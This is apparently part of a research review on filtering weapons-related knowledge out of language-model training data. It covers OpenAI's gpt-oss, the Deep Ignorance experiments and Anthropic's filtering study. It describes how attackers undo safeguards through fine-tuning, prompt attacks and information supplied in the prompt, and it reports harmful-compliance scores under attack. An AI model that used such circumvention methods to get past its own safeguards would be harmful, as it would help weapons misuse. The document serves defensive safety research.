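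Neither motive explains why OpenAI would name one kind of filter and not another, since disclosing that it filters weapons knowledge reveals no more than disclosing that it filters personal data. OpenAI has also released a privacy filter that anyone can run. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026), it finds details such as names and bank account numbers so that users can redact them, including from training data. Releasing a weapons filter in the same way, however, would reveal which subjects the developer considers most dangerous. Those are reasonable grounds for keeping the details private, but a company could still disclose that a filter exists, roughly how much it removes, and how much harmless knowledge is lost.

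Biderman also objected to what she called a story OpenAI likes to tell, that its data is too large for anyone to know what is in it. She said the claim had long angered her and that she wanted to show repeatedly that it was wrong. In its EU form, OpenAI reports filtering more than 10 trillion tokens of text for quality and safety, which partly supports her objection. Size alone doesn't prevent a developer from screening its data for a particular subject, although screening it accurately is harder.

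### What outside rules require

The EU form requires only disclosure. It has fields for the size of the data, its sources, the developer's crawlers, the use of customer data and AI-generated data, respect for copyright opt-outs, and measures against illegal content, but none for dangerous knowledge. A developer with a weapons filter could mention it in the optional last field, which is for any other information about data processing. OpenAI entered "N/A" in that field.

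Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 follows the same form. In it, Anthropic explains how its crawler treats paywalls, password protection and CAPTCHAs. These forms contain useful information for copyright holders and website owners, but very little for someone worried about biological weapons.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, goes slightly further. Its safety and security chapter, written for the most capable models, lists filtering and cleaning training data as an example safeguard but does not require it. The chapter specifically mentions text that might give a model undesirable tendencies, such as written reasoning that misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Filtering out such text is closer to the work of Tice and colleagues than to filtering out knowledge about weapons.

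California's Assembly Bill 2013, which became law in 2024, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether they cleaned or processed it and for what purpose. This law also requires only disclosure, so a developer can comply without filtering out anything dangerous.

Independent scorecards can reward disclosure that the law doesn't require. The first Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities published in 2023, gave developers credit for describing any filter they used against harmful content. It did not require them to have one, and a developer could have earned the credit by clearly describing a pornography filter without mentioning weapons.

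## OpenAI's gpt-oss: weapons-related filters in a released model

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), they were the company's first such models since GPT-2. The numbers in the names are their approximate sizes in billions of weights. The smaller model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, so it can run on a good laptop.

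OpenAI made two changes to the biology in its training data. It filtered the data to remove hazardous knowledge, and it cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. The two changes work differently, though people tend to discuss them together, partly because OpenAI's own researchers do. The only published evidence of an effect mostly concerns the dataset cuts.

### The filter from GPT-4o

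OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. In the vaguer launch post, OpenAI says that it removed "certain harmful data" related to CBRN, but not how much it kept.

OpenAI had disclosed the GPT-4o filters a year earlier, in a single bullet point of the system card it published in August 2024, three months after the model came out. OpenAI wrote that it used its Moderation API and safety classifiers to remove data that could contribute to harmful content or "information hazards". CBRN is the last of the examples listed, and OpenAI gave no figures for any of them.

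An information hazard is true information that could do harm if it spread, so OpenAI was describing content filtering and capability filtering in the same sentence. It also named the same tools for both, although the phrase "CBRN pre-training filters" in the later card suggests that it had built a separate classifier for weapons knowledge. OpenAI hasn't published what those filters look for, how accurate they are or how much text they remove.

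In the GPT-4o card, OpenAI described filtering as an extra layer of defence behind its post-training work. That secondary role was reasonable for GPT-4o, a closed-weight model. It is harder to justify for gpt-oss because, as OpenAI acknowledges in the gpt-oss card, determined attackers could train away the refusals. OpenAI may have made the filter stricter for gpt-oss, but it describes "reusing" the GPT-4o filter, which suggests that it didn't.

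OpenAI's main argument for releasing the models was its test results, not the filter. The company found that gpt-oss-120b fell below the High threshold for biological and chemical risk, and concluded that versions altered as an attacker might alter them did too. Because these tests measure only what the finished model can do, they can't show whether the filter contributed anything.

### Halving some of the biology data

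In a companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, five OpenAI researchers (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) report in one sentence that the company downsampled several biology-related pretraining datasets "by a factor of approximately two". OpenAI does not mention this in the model card's description of the training data.

Unlike a filter, downsampling reduces a whole dataset without separating dangerous documents from harmless ones. It needs no classifier, so it avoids classification errors, but it cannot completely remove a particular piece of knowledge.

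How much knowledge survives depends on how often the data repeats it. Suppose that OpenAI deleted a random half of the documents, and that *n* of the documents explained some fact. The chance that all of them disappeared is

$$P(\text{fact removed}) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n}$$

If half the documents are removed at random, a fact found in only one of them has a 50 percent chance of disappearing. The chance falls to about 3 percent for a fact found in five documents and 0.1 percent for one found in ten. These figures may overstate the loss, because the same fact may appear in web pages or in datasets that OpenAI left alone. Developers can also downsample by keeping every document and showing each one to the model less often, so that no fact disappears. Wallace and colleagues don't specify which method OpenAI used.

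Either way, the model trains on less text about the subject. That might make it less accurate on obscure details, but a model's performance usually changes slowly with the amount of data, so halving a few datasets would probably not remove a capable model's general knowledge of biology.

### The comparison with o4-mini

Wallace and colleagues tested whether the reduction in biology data had mattered by comparing gpt-oss-120b with o4-mini, a closed-weight reasoning model that OpenAI had released in April 2025 without making the same cut to its data. The two models had similar general ability, so gpt-oss should have done worse on biology if the cut had worked. The researchers used versions of both models that would answer the questions, because a refusal could have been mistaken for a lack of knowledge.

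The model card includes scores for both models on a range of general tests. (Wallace and colleagues used a near-final version of gpt-oss, so their own figures may differ slightly.)

| Test, score in percent | o4-mini | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, advanced science questions | 81.4 | 80.1 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 93.0 | 90.0 |
| MMLU translated into 14 languages, average | 85.2 | 81.3 |
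| AIME 2025, competition mathematics, with tools | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software engineering | 68.1 | 62.4 |
| HealthBench, health conversations | 50.1 | 57.6 |

The biology scores were also similar. Wallace and colleagues describe gpt-oss's biology performance as "not off trend", meaning it was about what one would expect from a model of its general ability.

They reach the disappointing conclusion that filtering the pretraining data brought no "easy wins" for safety. They also draw a more hopeful, tentative conclusion that an attacker might not gain much, at least quickly, by training gpt-oss further on biology data.

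The conclusion that putting the missing biology back would add little is less reassuring than it sounds, because the most likely reason is that the model already knows most of it. In that case, an attacker who gains nothing from extra training is no worse off. The conclusion also applies only to data like what OpenAI halved. The comparison doesn't show what a model would gain from the documents that the CBRN filter removed, which were presumably more dangerous.

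### What the comparison can show

Wallace and colleagues discuss this result under the heading of filtering, but they name the cut as the difference between the two models. They don't say whether OpenAI also used the CBRN filter on o4-mini, though it could have, since it already had the filter by then. If both models had it, comparing them could not reveal any effect of the filter. If only gpt-oss had it, the result is stronger evidence against filtering, because the filter and the cut together made no visible difference.

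The models also differ in ways unrelated to biology. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on mostly English text, with a focus on science, mathematics and coding, and has not published the size of o4-mini or the make-up of its data. OpenAI says the post-training was similar for both models, which leaves room for differences. In the model card, gpt-oss-120b trails o4-mini by about 9 points on the Swahili version of MMLU and about 8 on the Yoruba version. It leads by 7.5 points on HealthBench and by 12.5 on a harder set of HealthBench questions. With gaps that large in both directions, the filtering could have lowered gpt-oss's biology scores by a few points while some other difference between the models offset the loss.

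The HealthBench lead is an at least mildly encouraging sign that the filtering did little harm to related knowledge. HealthBench tests health conversations, which draw on some of the same knowledge as biology, and the model with less biology in its training data did better. But scores also depend on how well a model handles a conversation, so the lead may owe more to post-training than to the pretraining data.

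A smaller problem is that the paper describes the cut in two ways. According to the main text, OpenAI downsampled "several" biology-related datasets. According to the caption of the results chart, gpt-oss had half as much biology-related pretraining data as o4-mini. Both can be true only if those datasets held nearly all the biology, which seems unlikely for a model trained on trillions of tokens, because biology is scattered across encyclopaedias, news, textbooks and forums. If much of it was outside the datasets that OpenAI downsampled, the real reduction was less than half, and the lack of an effect is even less surprising.

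The choice of tests also matters. A filter that removed only explicit weapons material might not change scores on a test like WMDP, which uses harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge. Unchanged scores would therefore not show whether the filter had removed something important or very little.

So the comparison is decent evidence that halving some biology datasets does not noticeably weaken a strong model on biology tests. It is weak evidence about the CBRN filter, and almost no evidence about what a broader or more accurate filter could do.

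### Greenblatt's doubts and O'Brien's reply

Soon after the release, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, doubted that the filtering had achieved much. To him, gpt-oss-120b seemed nearly as capable as o4-mini or the larger o3, and he saw no substantial drop on any biology task. He was particularly struck by the score on a virology troubleshooting test. He would have hoped for the filter to remove enough virology to lower that score a great deal, but apparently it had not done so.

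His best guess was that the filter did very little, but he also gave roughly a 40 percent chance that it had a big effect. This mattered to his view of the release as a whole. He thought it unlikely but plausible, at perhaps 25 percent, that people would later judge the model to have met OpenAI's High threshold for CBRN risk, and he counted the quality of the filtering among the big uncertainties. (He tentatively supported the release anyway.)

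The virology score is better evidence than the overlap with o4-mini because it depends less on what OpenAI did to its other models. A filter that removed most of virology should noticeably lower a virology score. The lack of a drop is evidence against a broad filter, but much weaker evidence against a narrow one aimed at weapons protocols. Greenblatt may well think such a narrow filter isn't worth much, but what OpenAI should have removed is a separate question from whether its filter worked.

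Another commenter objected that gpt-oss was weaker than it appeared, because it did well on well-known tests but fell behind o4-mini on private or unusual ones. Greenblatt found this plausible. If the commenter is right, the two models are less closely matched in general ability than they seem, and the biology scores may also be inflated. Comparing test scores would then be an even less reliable way to judge what the data changes did.

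Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, replied that nobody outside OpenAI could draw strong conclusions in either direction. He was glad that OpenAI acknowledged filtering as one of its safeguards, but the company had not disclosed how much effort it put in, how much data it removed or how sophisticated the filter was. He expected it could disclose far more without revealing trade secrets. He also asked whether anyone had known about the filtering for GPT-4o, since he studied the subject and had not heard of it. He found it interesting that OpenAI was still using the same filters a year later.

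To answer his question, OpenAI had published it in the bullet point described above. A specialist could miss the disclosure, which suggests it was not very prominent.

O'Brien is right about the evidence, and his point applies to optimists as much as to Greenblatt.

OpenAI could settle the matter by training a matching model without the filter. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, so a second copy would be expensive. But gpt-oss-20b took about a tenth of that. At, say, two dollars an hour, an unfiltered copy of that model would cost a little over $400,000, and OpenAI would not have to release it. O'Brien and colleagues trained matched models of this kind for *Deep Ignorance*.

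### Later open-weight releases

Nothing in OpenAI's later open-weight models suggests a change in approach, mainly because none of them required a new decision about dangerous knowledge. In October 2025 the company released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that label content according to a written policy. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes them as fine-tuned versions of the gpt-oss models, so they inherited the effects of the earlier filter and cut. OpenAI added no biological or cybersecurity data in the fine-tuning, so it applied its earlier risk assessment to the new models.

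In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, the tool for finding personal details, which it did pretrain from scratch. OpenAI (2026) says in the model card that pretraining followed the routines used for gpt-oss. Those routines may or may not include the CBRN filters, but this hardly matters here because the model has 1.5 billion weights, about an eightieth as many as gpt-oss-120b, and OpenAI converted it from writing text to labelling it.

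OpenAI lists no open-weight releases between 9 July and 4 November 2026, so the filters it built for GPT-4o in 2024 remain the only weapons-related filters it has publicly tied to an open-weight release.

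## Deep Ignorance: models trained without dual-use biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues made the comparison that is missing for gpt-oss, using smaller models they trained themselves. They work at the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and the University of Oxford. The paper came out in August 2025, days after gpt-oss, and appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The researchers released the models and code but withheld the text they had removed from the training data as a precaution.

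The Deep Ignorance researchers wanted a safeguard that would last after a developer publishes a model's weights. Earlier defences worked on the finished model, and anyone could undo them within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, each of which adjusts the weights once using a small batch of text. The researchers expected a model that had never learned a dangerous fact to be much harder to misuse.

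### Matched models

Each model has 6.9 billion weights, about a seventeenth as many as gpt-oss-120b, and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from DCLM, a public collection of English web pages. The last 50 billion were for a final stage, often called annealing or midtraining, in which developers use better and more specialised text. Half of these tokens were more web text, about 30 percent were academic papers and Wikipedia, and the rest were mostly instructions and answers.

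The team used more scientific text than usual in this final stage so that the unfiltered model would learn some of the biology in WMDP, the proxy test for weapons knowledge. If that model had scored no better than guessing, filtering could not have produced a lower score. Training continued until the unfiltered model got about half of the biology questions right.

The filtered models had the same design, settings and number of training tokens as the unfiltered model. Because the filter left less text, they were trained on some documents more than once. Otherwise only the data differed, so it is reasonable to attribute a gap in scores to the filter. But a gap of half a point probably means little, because the paper gives the unfiltered model's score on one set of questions as 43.0, 43.2 and 43.6 percent in different places.

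Training one model took about 15,600 hours of chip time, or five days on 128 Nvidia H100s. O'Brien and colleagues report that a $476,000 computing contract covered all the pretraining. That is a lot for an academic group, but by the estimate above, a single unfiltered copy of gpt-oss-20b would cost about the same.

### The two-stage filter

The filter begins with a word list. To build it, the researchers had Meta's language model Llama 3.3 read about 15,000 papers that the WMDP team had labelled as containing proxy knowledge, and pick out technical terms that rarely appear in general text. Llama then checked each term for relevance, and the researchers dropped those that were too common in ordinary biology papers, leaving about 6,000. The filter flags any document containing at least two of these terms. Looking up words takes very little computing power, and about 92 percent of web documents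 passed without further inspection.

A classifier can then review the flagged documents. For this, the team trained ModernBERT, a small language model, on about 198,000 labelled examples. The expert-labelled examples were almost all scientific papers, but the same knowledge might also appear in a lecture or an exam. So the team had a language model rewrite papers in those forms, and added web pages that Llama had labelled.

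Deep Ignorance concentrates on two versions of the filter. The "strong" filter used only the word list and deleted everything it flagged, which came to 8.42 percent of documents in the first stage of training and 9.36 percent in the last. The "weak" filter did the same in the first stage, which supplied ten elevenths of the training text, so its name is a little misleading. In the last stage, it sent flagged documents to the classifier and deleted 4.96 percent of documents. The researchers replaced these with documents that the list had flagged and the classifier had cleared, so the model still saw a similar amount of science.

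Running both steps on all the data would add 0.83 percent to the compute used for training, and the weak filter added 0.61 percent. About half of the 0.83 percent was for writing synthetic examples for the classifier, which a developer needs to do only once. The percentage should also fall for larger models, because training compute grows with both the size of the model and the amount of text, while screening compute depends mainly on the amount of text. The extra compute is therefore a poor reason for a large developer not to filter.

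### Harmless text in the removed pile

Both main filters removed a lot of text that had nothing to do with weapons. In the web text, the classifier rated only about one in nine flagged documents as more likely than not to be a target, but both filters deleted the rest too.

O'Brien and colleagues print twelve randomly chosen documents that the weak filter removed from the last stage, two from each of six sources. Most are ordinary medicine or biology, such as a review of possible causes of Crohn's disease. Four aren't about biology: a news item on oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic, a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, a programmer's question about protecting software from copying, and a set of sentences to translate into French. The classifier had scored all twelve, but its threshold was 0.0105, so it kept only text that it rated almost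 certainly harmless.

The researchers say they deliberately removed too much data to miss as little as possible, and they acknowledge that their filters "likely have high false-positive rates". The University of Oxford's press release, *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, is therefore wrong to describe the pipeline as removing "only the relevant materials".

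### Questions that a model can answer by guessing

WMDP's biology section has 1,273 questions, and a model can guess many of the answers. Three language models that saw only the answer options scored between 50 and 55 percent, about as well as the team's unfiltered model did with the questions included. One of the three had finished collecting its training data before WMDP came out, so it can't have memorised the answers. A model could therefore still score fairly well after a filter had removed all the relevant knowledge.

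To address this, the researchers dropped the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, which left 868. They also converted 1,076 questions to a format they call cloze, in which the model never sees the options side by side and so can't compare them to pick the odd one out. For each question, they measured the probability the model assigned to each of the four answers as a continuation of the question, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable answer as its choice. They left out questions that make no sense without the list of options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer.

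A filtered model might also score badly because the filter had removed examples of multiple-choice exams, leaving it with little practice with the format. To check, the team trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on nearly 99,000 extra multiple-choice documents, screened with the word list. Both gained about 2 points on the biology questions and the gap stayed the same, so the filtered model's lower score seemed to come from lacking knowledge.

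### What the filtered models knew

Random guessing would score about 25 percent on the biology rows of this table, the rows where a lower score is better.

| Test, score in percent | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| WMDP biology, the 405 guessable questions | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| WMDP biology, the other 868 questions | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |
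| WMDP biology, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag, plausible continuations | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

With the options hidden, both filtered models scored at about the level of chance. On the 868 questions they scored 34 or 35 percent, which is 9 or 10 points above chance, so on that measure the filter removed only about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. But some of those questions can still be guessed. The published totals imply that the three models that weren't shown the questions would get 27 to 34 percent of the 868 right, so the filtered models' scores may reflect little real knowledge.

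General ability hardly changed. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter lowered it by almost nothing. The model trained with the weak filter gained 7 points on LAMBADA, but filtering probably didn't cause this, because the unfiltered model's score there rose by almost 10 points after the extra exam practice. In their blog post for EleutherAI, O'Brien and colleagues write that they were surprised removing so much text did so little damage, and that they now think filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

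That seems a fair reading of these scores, but they come from weak models. The unfiltered model beat chance by only 11 points with the options hidden, so the filter had only 11 points to remove. Meta's Llama 3.1, at a similar size, scored 46 percent on the same questions. The best models now score about twice as high on MMLU. A much stronger model might notice the loss of a tenth of its data more, or might work out some of the missing biology from the rest. (Rathi and Radford have since tested how filtering changes with size.)

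The filter also had an advantage that a developer would lack in practice. The researchers built it from a labelled collection that includes the papers behind the WMDP exam questions, so it was well suited to lowering scores on that exam. A developer worried about real weapons would first have to decide which knowledge is dangerous and then find experts to label examples. O'Brien and colleagues say they didn't take on this problem and used WMDP as the target instead.

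Even so, the result is far more encouraging than OpenAI's with gpt-oss, and the methods probably explain much of the difference. OpenAI's filtering probably left most facts somewhere in the data, whereas the word list in Deep Ignorance caught nearly all the target documents in testing. In an experiment at Anthropic, Chen and colleagues also lowered scores on dangerous knowledge by filtering.

### Resistance to fine-tuning

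The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, one of the strongest post-training defences then available. Circuit breaking trains a finished model so that its internal activity is scrambled whenever a chosen subject comes up. They also tried a version that adds latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity to draw out the unwanted knowledge and trains the model to resist.

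Before anyone tampered with the models, filtering and circuit breaking did about equally well. Circuit breaking gave slightly lower scores on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering gave slightly lower scores when the options were hidden. Based on these results, a company that serves a closed-weight model would have little reason to choose filtering, since circuit breaking doesn't require it to pretrain again.

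Filtering withstood fine-tuning better than circuit breaking alone. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model further on the WMDP papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models with circuit breaking alone returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small part of this training. The filtered models also improved, but they still finished noticeably below the unfiltered model's starting score. In the ten earlier papers the team looked at that had tried to bring out this kind of knowledge by fine-tuning, the longest run was 3,000 steps.

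Fine-tuning on unrelated text, in this case Wikipedia articles, also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't change the filtered models' biology scores. A company could therefore remove circuit breaking by accident while adapting an open-weight model to its own documents. Filtering avoids this risk, which may be its most practical advantage for ordinary users.

The researchers report that filtered models withstand more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with post-training defences. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) makes a slightly stronger claim, summarising this work and Rathi and Radford's as showing that undoing a filter takes "orders of magnitude" more computing.

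"Withstands" here means only that a model still scores below the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues use that standard for resistance in the blog post, and they don't expect filtering to survive unlimited training on good data. Stephen Casper, who co-led the project, made a stronger claim in the University of Oxford's press release, saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The blog post's description is more accurate, since every model's score rose with fine-tuning.

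Deep Ignorance acknowledges that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not very many in absolute terms. Anyone who can run 100 steps has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. The researchers hope that attackers will instead be limited by a lack of good data. WMDP's makers spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble than a harmless proxy. That difficulty might stop an amateur, but it is much less likely to stop a well-funded group with its own biologists. The paper leaves open how the effort of collecting such data relates to what an attacker would gain from it.

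### Information supplied in the prompt

Filtering the training data does not stop a model from using facts it reads while answering, such as those in a document the user pastes in or a page a search tool finds.

To measure this, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a different WMDP paper. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial for one who had it. Each model was tested twice, first without the abstracts and then with them. The filtered models scored near chance without the abstracts, but with them they did almost as well as the unfiltered model. Finding an answer in a passage mostly takes general reading ability, which the researchers had deliberately left intact when filtering.

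Circuit breaking did better than filtering when the answer was in the prompt, because it disrupts the model whenever the subject comes up, wherever the information comes from. Filtered models with circuit breaking mostly failed the questions even then. The two defences therefore cover different weaknesses, and models with both did best against individual attacks, although combined attacks beat every defence tested.

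How bad this is depends on who is using the model. In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues argued that a person who can give the model a search tool could use it directly, so the model would add little. This is plausible for a simple question answered in one abstract, but less convincing for a long project in which a model might find, combine and explain many papers that a novice couldn't follow.

The same weakness could be useful to a company with a closed-weight model. The researchers suggest training the model without dual-use knowledge, then connecting it to a database of that knowledge only for trusted users, such as a vaccine laboratory, and not for anonymous accounts. An attacker who got past the safeguards would then gain less than from a model such as Fable 5, whose weights contain the abilities that Anthropic withholds. But this arrangement would probably serve experts less well than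 a model trained on the subject, because the filtered models performed slightly worse than the unfiltered one even when given the right abstract.

### Teaching the model false biology

Deep Ignorance tested whether adding false information would help more than only removing true information. The researchers had Claude rewrite the WMDP papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice. The other replaced the dangerous subject matter with a jumble of high-school cell biology. They mixed these documents into the last stage of training for models whose data had already gone through the strong filter.

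Training on the false documents didn't work. The models seemed slightly slower to learn the real material in fine-tuning, but only on the multiple-choice questions. On other tests the false documents made no difference or made things worse, and they often raised the models' scores on the biology exam. This was surprising, because false text shouldn't teach true facts. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology made the models better at spotting which answers sound right. They also think that rewriting each paper separately produced thousands of unrelated errors instead of a consistent false account that a model could learn. Anthropic researchers had earlier changed a model's beliefs with synthetic documents, so more carefully written documents may still work.

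### Harms that need precise knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues also tested their hypothesis that filtering works against harms that require precise knowledge but does little against tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests.

Deep Ignorance tested two models from Maini and colleagues, each with 1.7 billion weights. One was trained on unfiltered data and the other on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and both were later trained to follow instructions. The team attacked both models in several ways, gave them 250 harmful requests, and had GPT-4o grade how far each answer complied and how useful it would be. In the table, a higher score means more harmful help.

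| Harmful compliance | Unfiltered | Filtered for toxic and harmful text |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Attack through the prompt | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Fine-tuning, first method | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Fine-tuning, second method | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The filtered model behaved perfectly when it wasn't attacked. Under attack it did no better than the unfiltered model, and one prompt attack worked considerably better on it than on the unfiltered model. Two other attacks barely worked on either. About 1,200 steps of fine-tuning erased the filter's benefit, while the models filtered for biology kept part of theirs through 10,000 steps. Adding circuit breaking to both models gave the filtered one a small advantage after fine-tuning, with a score of 0.38 against 0.51 by the first method.

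"Deep Ignorance" is the most direct published evidence that the two kinds of filtering differ in how long their effects last. It fits the explanation that a model needs only a few examples to learn to comply with a request, because it already has the language for it, whereas technical facts take a lot of text to teach. O'Brien and colleagues report that Lee and colleagues (2025) also got lasting results when they removed abilities from very small models by training them on curated data.

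The comparison is imperfect because the two pairs of models differ in size, training data and post-training, and the researchers scored one pair on exam answers and the other on compliance. The models trained on data filtered for toxicity are also small, and the paper warns against assuming that large ones would behave the same way. A better experiment would apply both filters to the same corpus, train matched models, and attack them all with the same effort. On the evidence so far, developers should rely mainly on post-training to make a model polite, but should consider the training data first if they want it to lack dangerous knowledge.

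### O'Brien's later warning

In autumn 2026 Kyle O'Brien warned that filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe, because attackers can still fine-tune them or supply the information in the prompt. He thought aggressive filtering might work for a time but would stop working as models became more capable, and he worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution. Another researcher asked which companies he meant, because they had seen little about filtering from developers of open models.

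O'Brien's paper had reported both weaknesses, but he regretted its emphasis. He thought it had dwelt too much on what filtering could achieve and made its prospects look too good. He also took back the argument in the footnote about search tools. He wrote that he had been thinking of the chatbots of 2025, which added little for someone who could search. By late 2026 he was using teams of AI agents to run his experiments and found them enormously helpful, although he already knew how to program. An attacker who has the right papers might likewise gain a great deal from a model that can read them and plan the work.

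He pointed readers to a survey of the wider problem, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). He wants a model that neither learns the dangerous knowledge nor can reason about it when someone supplies it, and he thinks this needs new science because scaling up existing methods won't be enough.

In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi reported some progress on making filtered-out knowledge harder to relearn. They trained models on filtered text and, at intervals during pretraining, adjusted the weights to make the models worse at predicting medical papers, which stood in for dangerous knowledge. A model with 1 billion weights then needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to match an unfiltered model's predictions as it did after filtering alone. The gain is large, but it was measured in a small model and on harmless material.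 Stopping a model from using information in its prompt is a separate problem, and probably a harder one, because the model needs the same ability for nearly all its other tasks.

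## Anthropic's weapons-data experiment and its decision not to rely on filtering

Anthropic published its own filtering experiment in August 2025, two weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss. The researchers were optimistic about removing CBRN text from training data. But by early 2026, an Anthropic employee was publicly explaining why the company had decided not to rely on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the measured drop sounds large as a percentage but amounts to a small number of exam questions.

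### Choosing a classifier

Chen and colleagues first compared several ways of recognising CBRN text.

| Classifier | How it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned small model | Learns from documents labelled harmful or harmless | Low enough to scan the whole corpus |
| Prompted large model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet applies written rules about what counts as harmful | Too high to scan the whole corpus |
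| Holdout loss | Compares how well two models predict a document, one of them specialised in CBRN text | High |
| FastText | Weighs single words and pairs of words | Far lower than the small model |
| Name matching | Measures how densely a document mentions names from a list | Lowest |

The team had no labelled documents to test these on, so it had Claude write some. For the harmless documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. For the harmful ones, a version of Sonnet that doesn't refuse requests answered questions from WMDP. The researchers then gave each classifier except the name list an F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

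$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The prompted Sonnet came first with 0.96, and the fine-tuned small model came second with 0.94.

Scores like these are a poor guide to performance on a real corpus, where harmful documents are rare. If half the test documents were harmful, a classifier that caught 96 percent of them and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the harmless ones would have an F1 score of 0.96. On a corpus where one document in a thousand is harmful, the same classifier would have a precision of about 2 percent and an F1 score of about 0.05.

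Sonnet was too expensive to run on all the pretraining data, so the small model scanned it instead. The researchers also tried adding the name list to the small model, and tried adding the prompted Sonnet as a second step. The name list made no consistent difference, perhaps because the small model already caught most of the same documents. Adding Sonnet made the filter worse. Models trained on data from this combined filter scored slightly higher on WMDP than models trained on unfiltered data.

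Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones, on which Sonnet had done well. They also suspect that harm is hard to define in written rules, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn finer distinctions from labelled examples. Both explanations are plausible, but there may be a simpler one. If Sonnet's job was to confirm the small model's flags, it could only return documents to the training data, which would weaken the filter. The slight rise in the score may also be noise.

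### A third of the margin, or three questions in a hundred

The team chose the fine-tuned small model, then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the other on filtered data. It drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models in each pair trained on the same number of examples.

At the chosen threshold, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Since guessing scores 25 percent, the researchers compared how far each model was above that:

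$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

Chen and colleagues correctly report in their summary that filtering removed one third of the model's margin over chance. The score fell by 2.9 percentage points, or about three questions in a hundred. If each model had learned some of the answers and guessed the rest at random, the unfiltered model had learned about 12 answers in a hundred and the filtered one about 8.

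The drop is probably real. Chen and colleagues report an uncertainty of 0.4 points for each score, and if those are standard errors, the reduction is likely to be between 28 and 39 percent of the margin above chance. But the unfiltered model showed little of this knowledge to begin with. It scored 33.7 percent, below the 46 percent that always choosing the longest answer gets on WMDP's biology questions. Results from such a weak model are a poor basis for predictions about the models Anthropic sells.

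To measure harmless capabilities, the researchers tested the models on MMLU as a whole, its chemistry and biology questions separately, mathematics, and predicting code and ordinary prose. Performance did not drop significantly on any of these at the chosen threshold. The mathematics results were noisy, with filtering helping at some thresholds and hurting at others.

The researchers picked that threshold after trying several, which tends to make a result look better than it is, though they also show the trade-off at other settings. They describe the models only as medium-sized and don't report how much text the filter removed. They also did not determine how much of the lost knowledge an attacker could restore by fine-tuning, which O'Brien and colleagues were testing at the same time.

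### Wei's case for relying on other safeguards

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, gave the company's reasons in a post on X around the start of 2026, which a forum participant later quoted at length. Wei first acknowledged filtering's main advantage, that a model with little knowledge of a dangerous subject can't help much with it, even if an attacker gets around its refusals or steals its weights.

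Anthropic had looked into filtering out data on chemical and biological weapons. According to Wei, removing only the text directly about weapons had fairly small effects on what the models could do in those fields. Broader filtering had mixed results. More research might have improved them, but Wei expected that success would require removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry. Anthropic wasn't sure that the reduction in risk would be worth making its models much less useful to scientists.

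Wei also expected filtering to work less well over time, because models increasingly look things up instead of relying on what they learned in training. Anthropic had tried filtering that kind of data too, but didn't think it gave enough assurance. The company preferred its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with a finished model. Wei thought they gave strong protection and were much easier to adapt to new threats and attacks.

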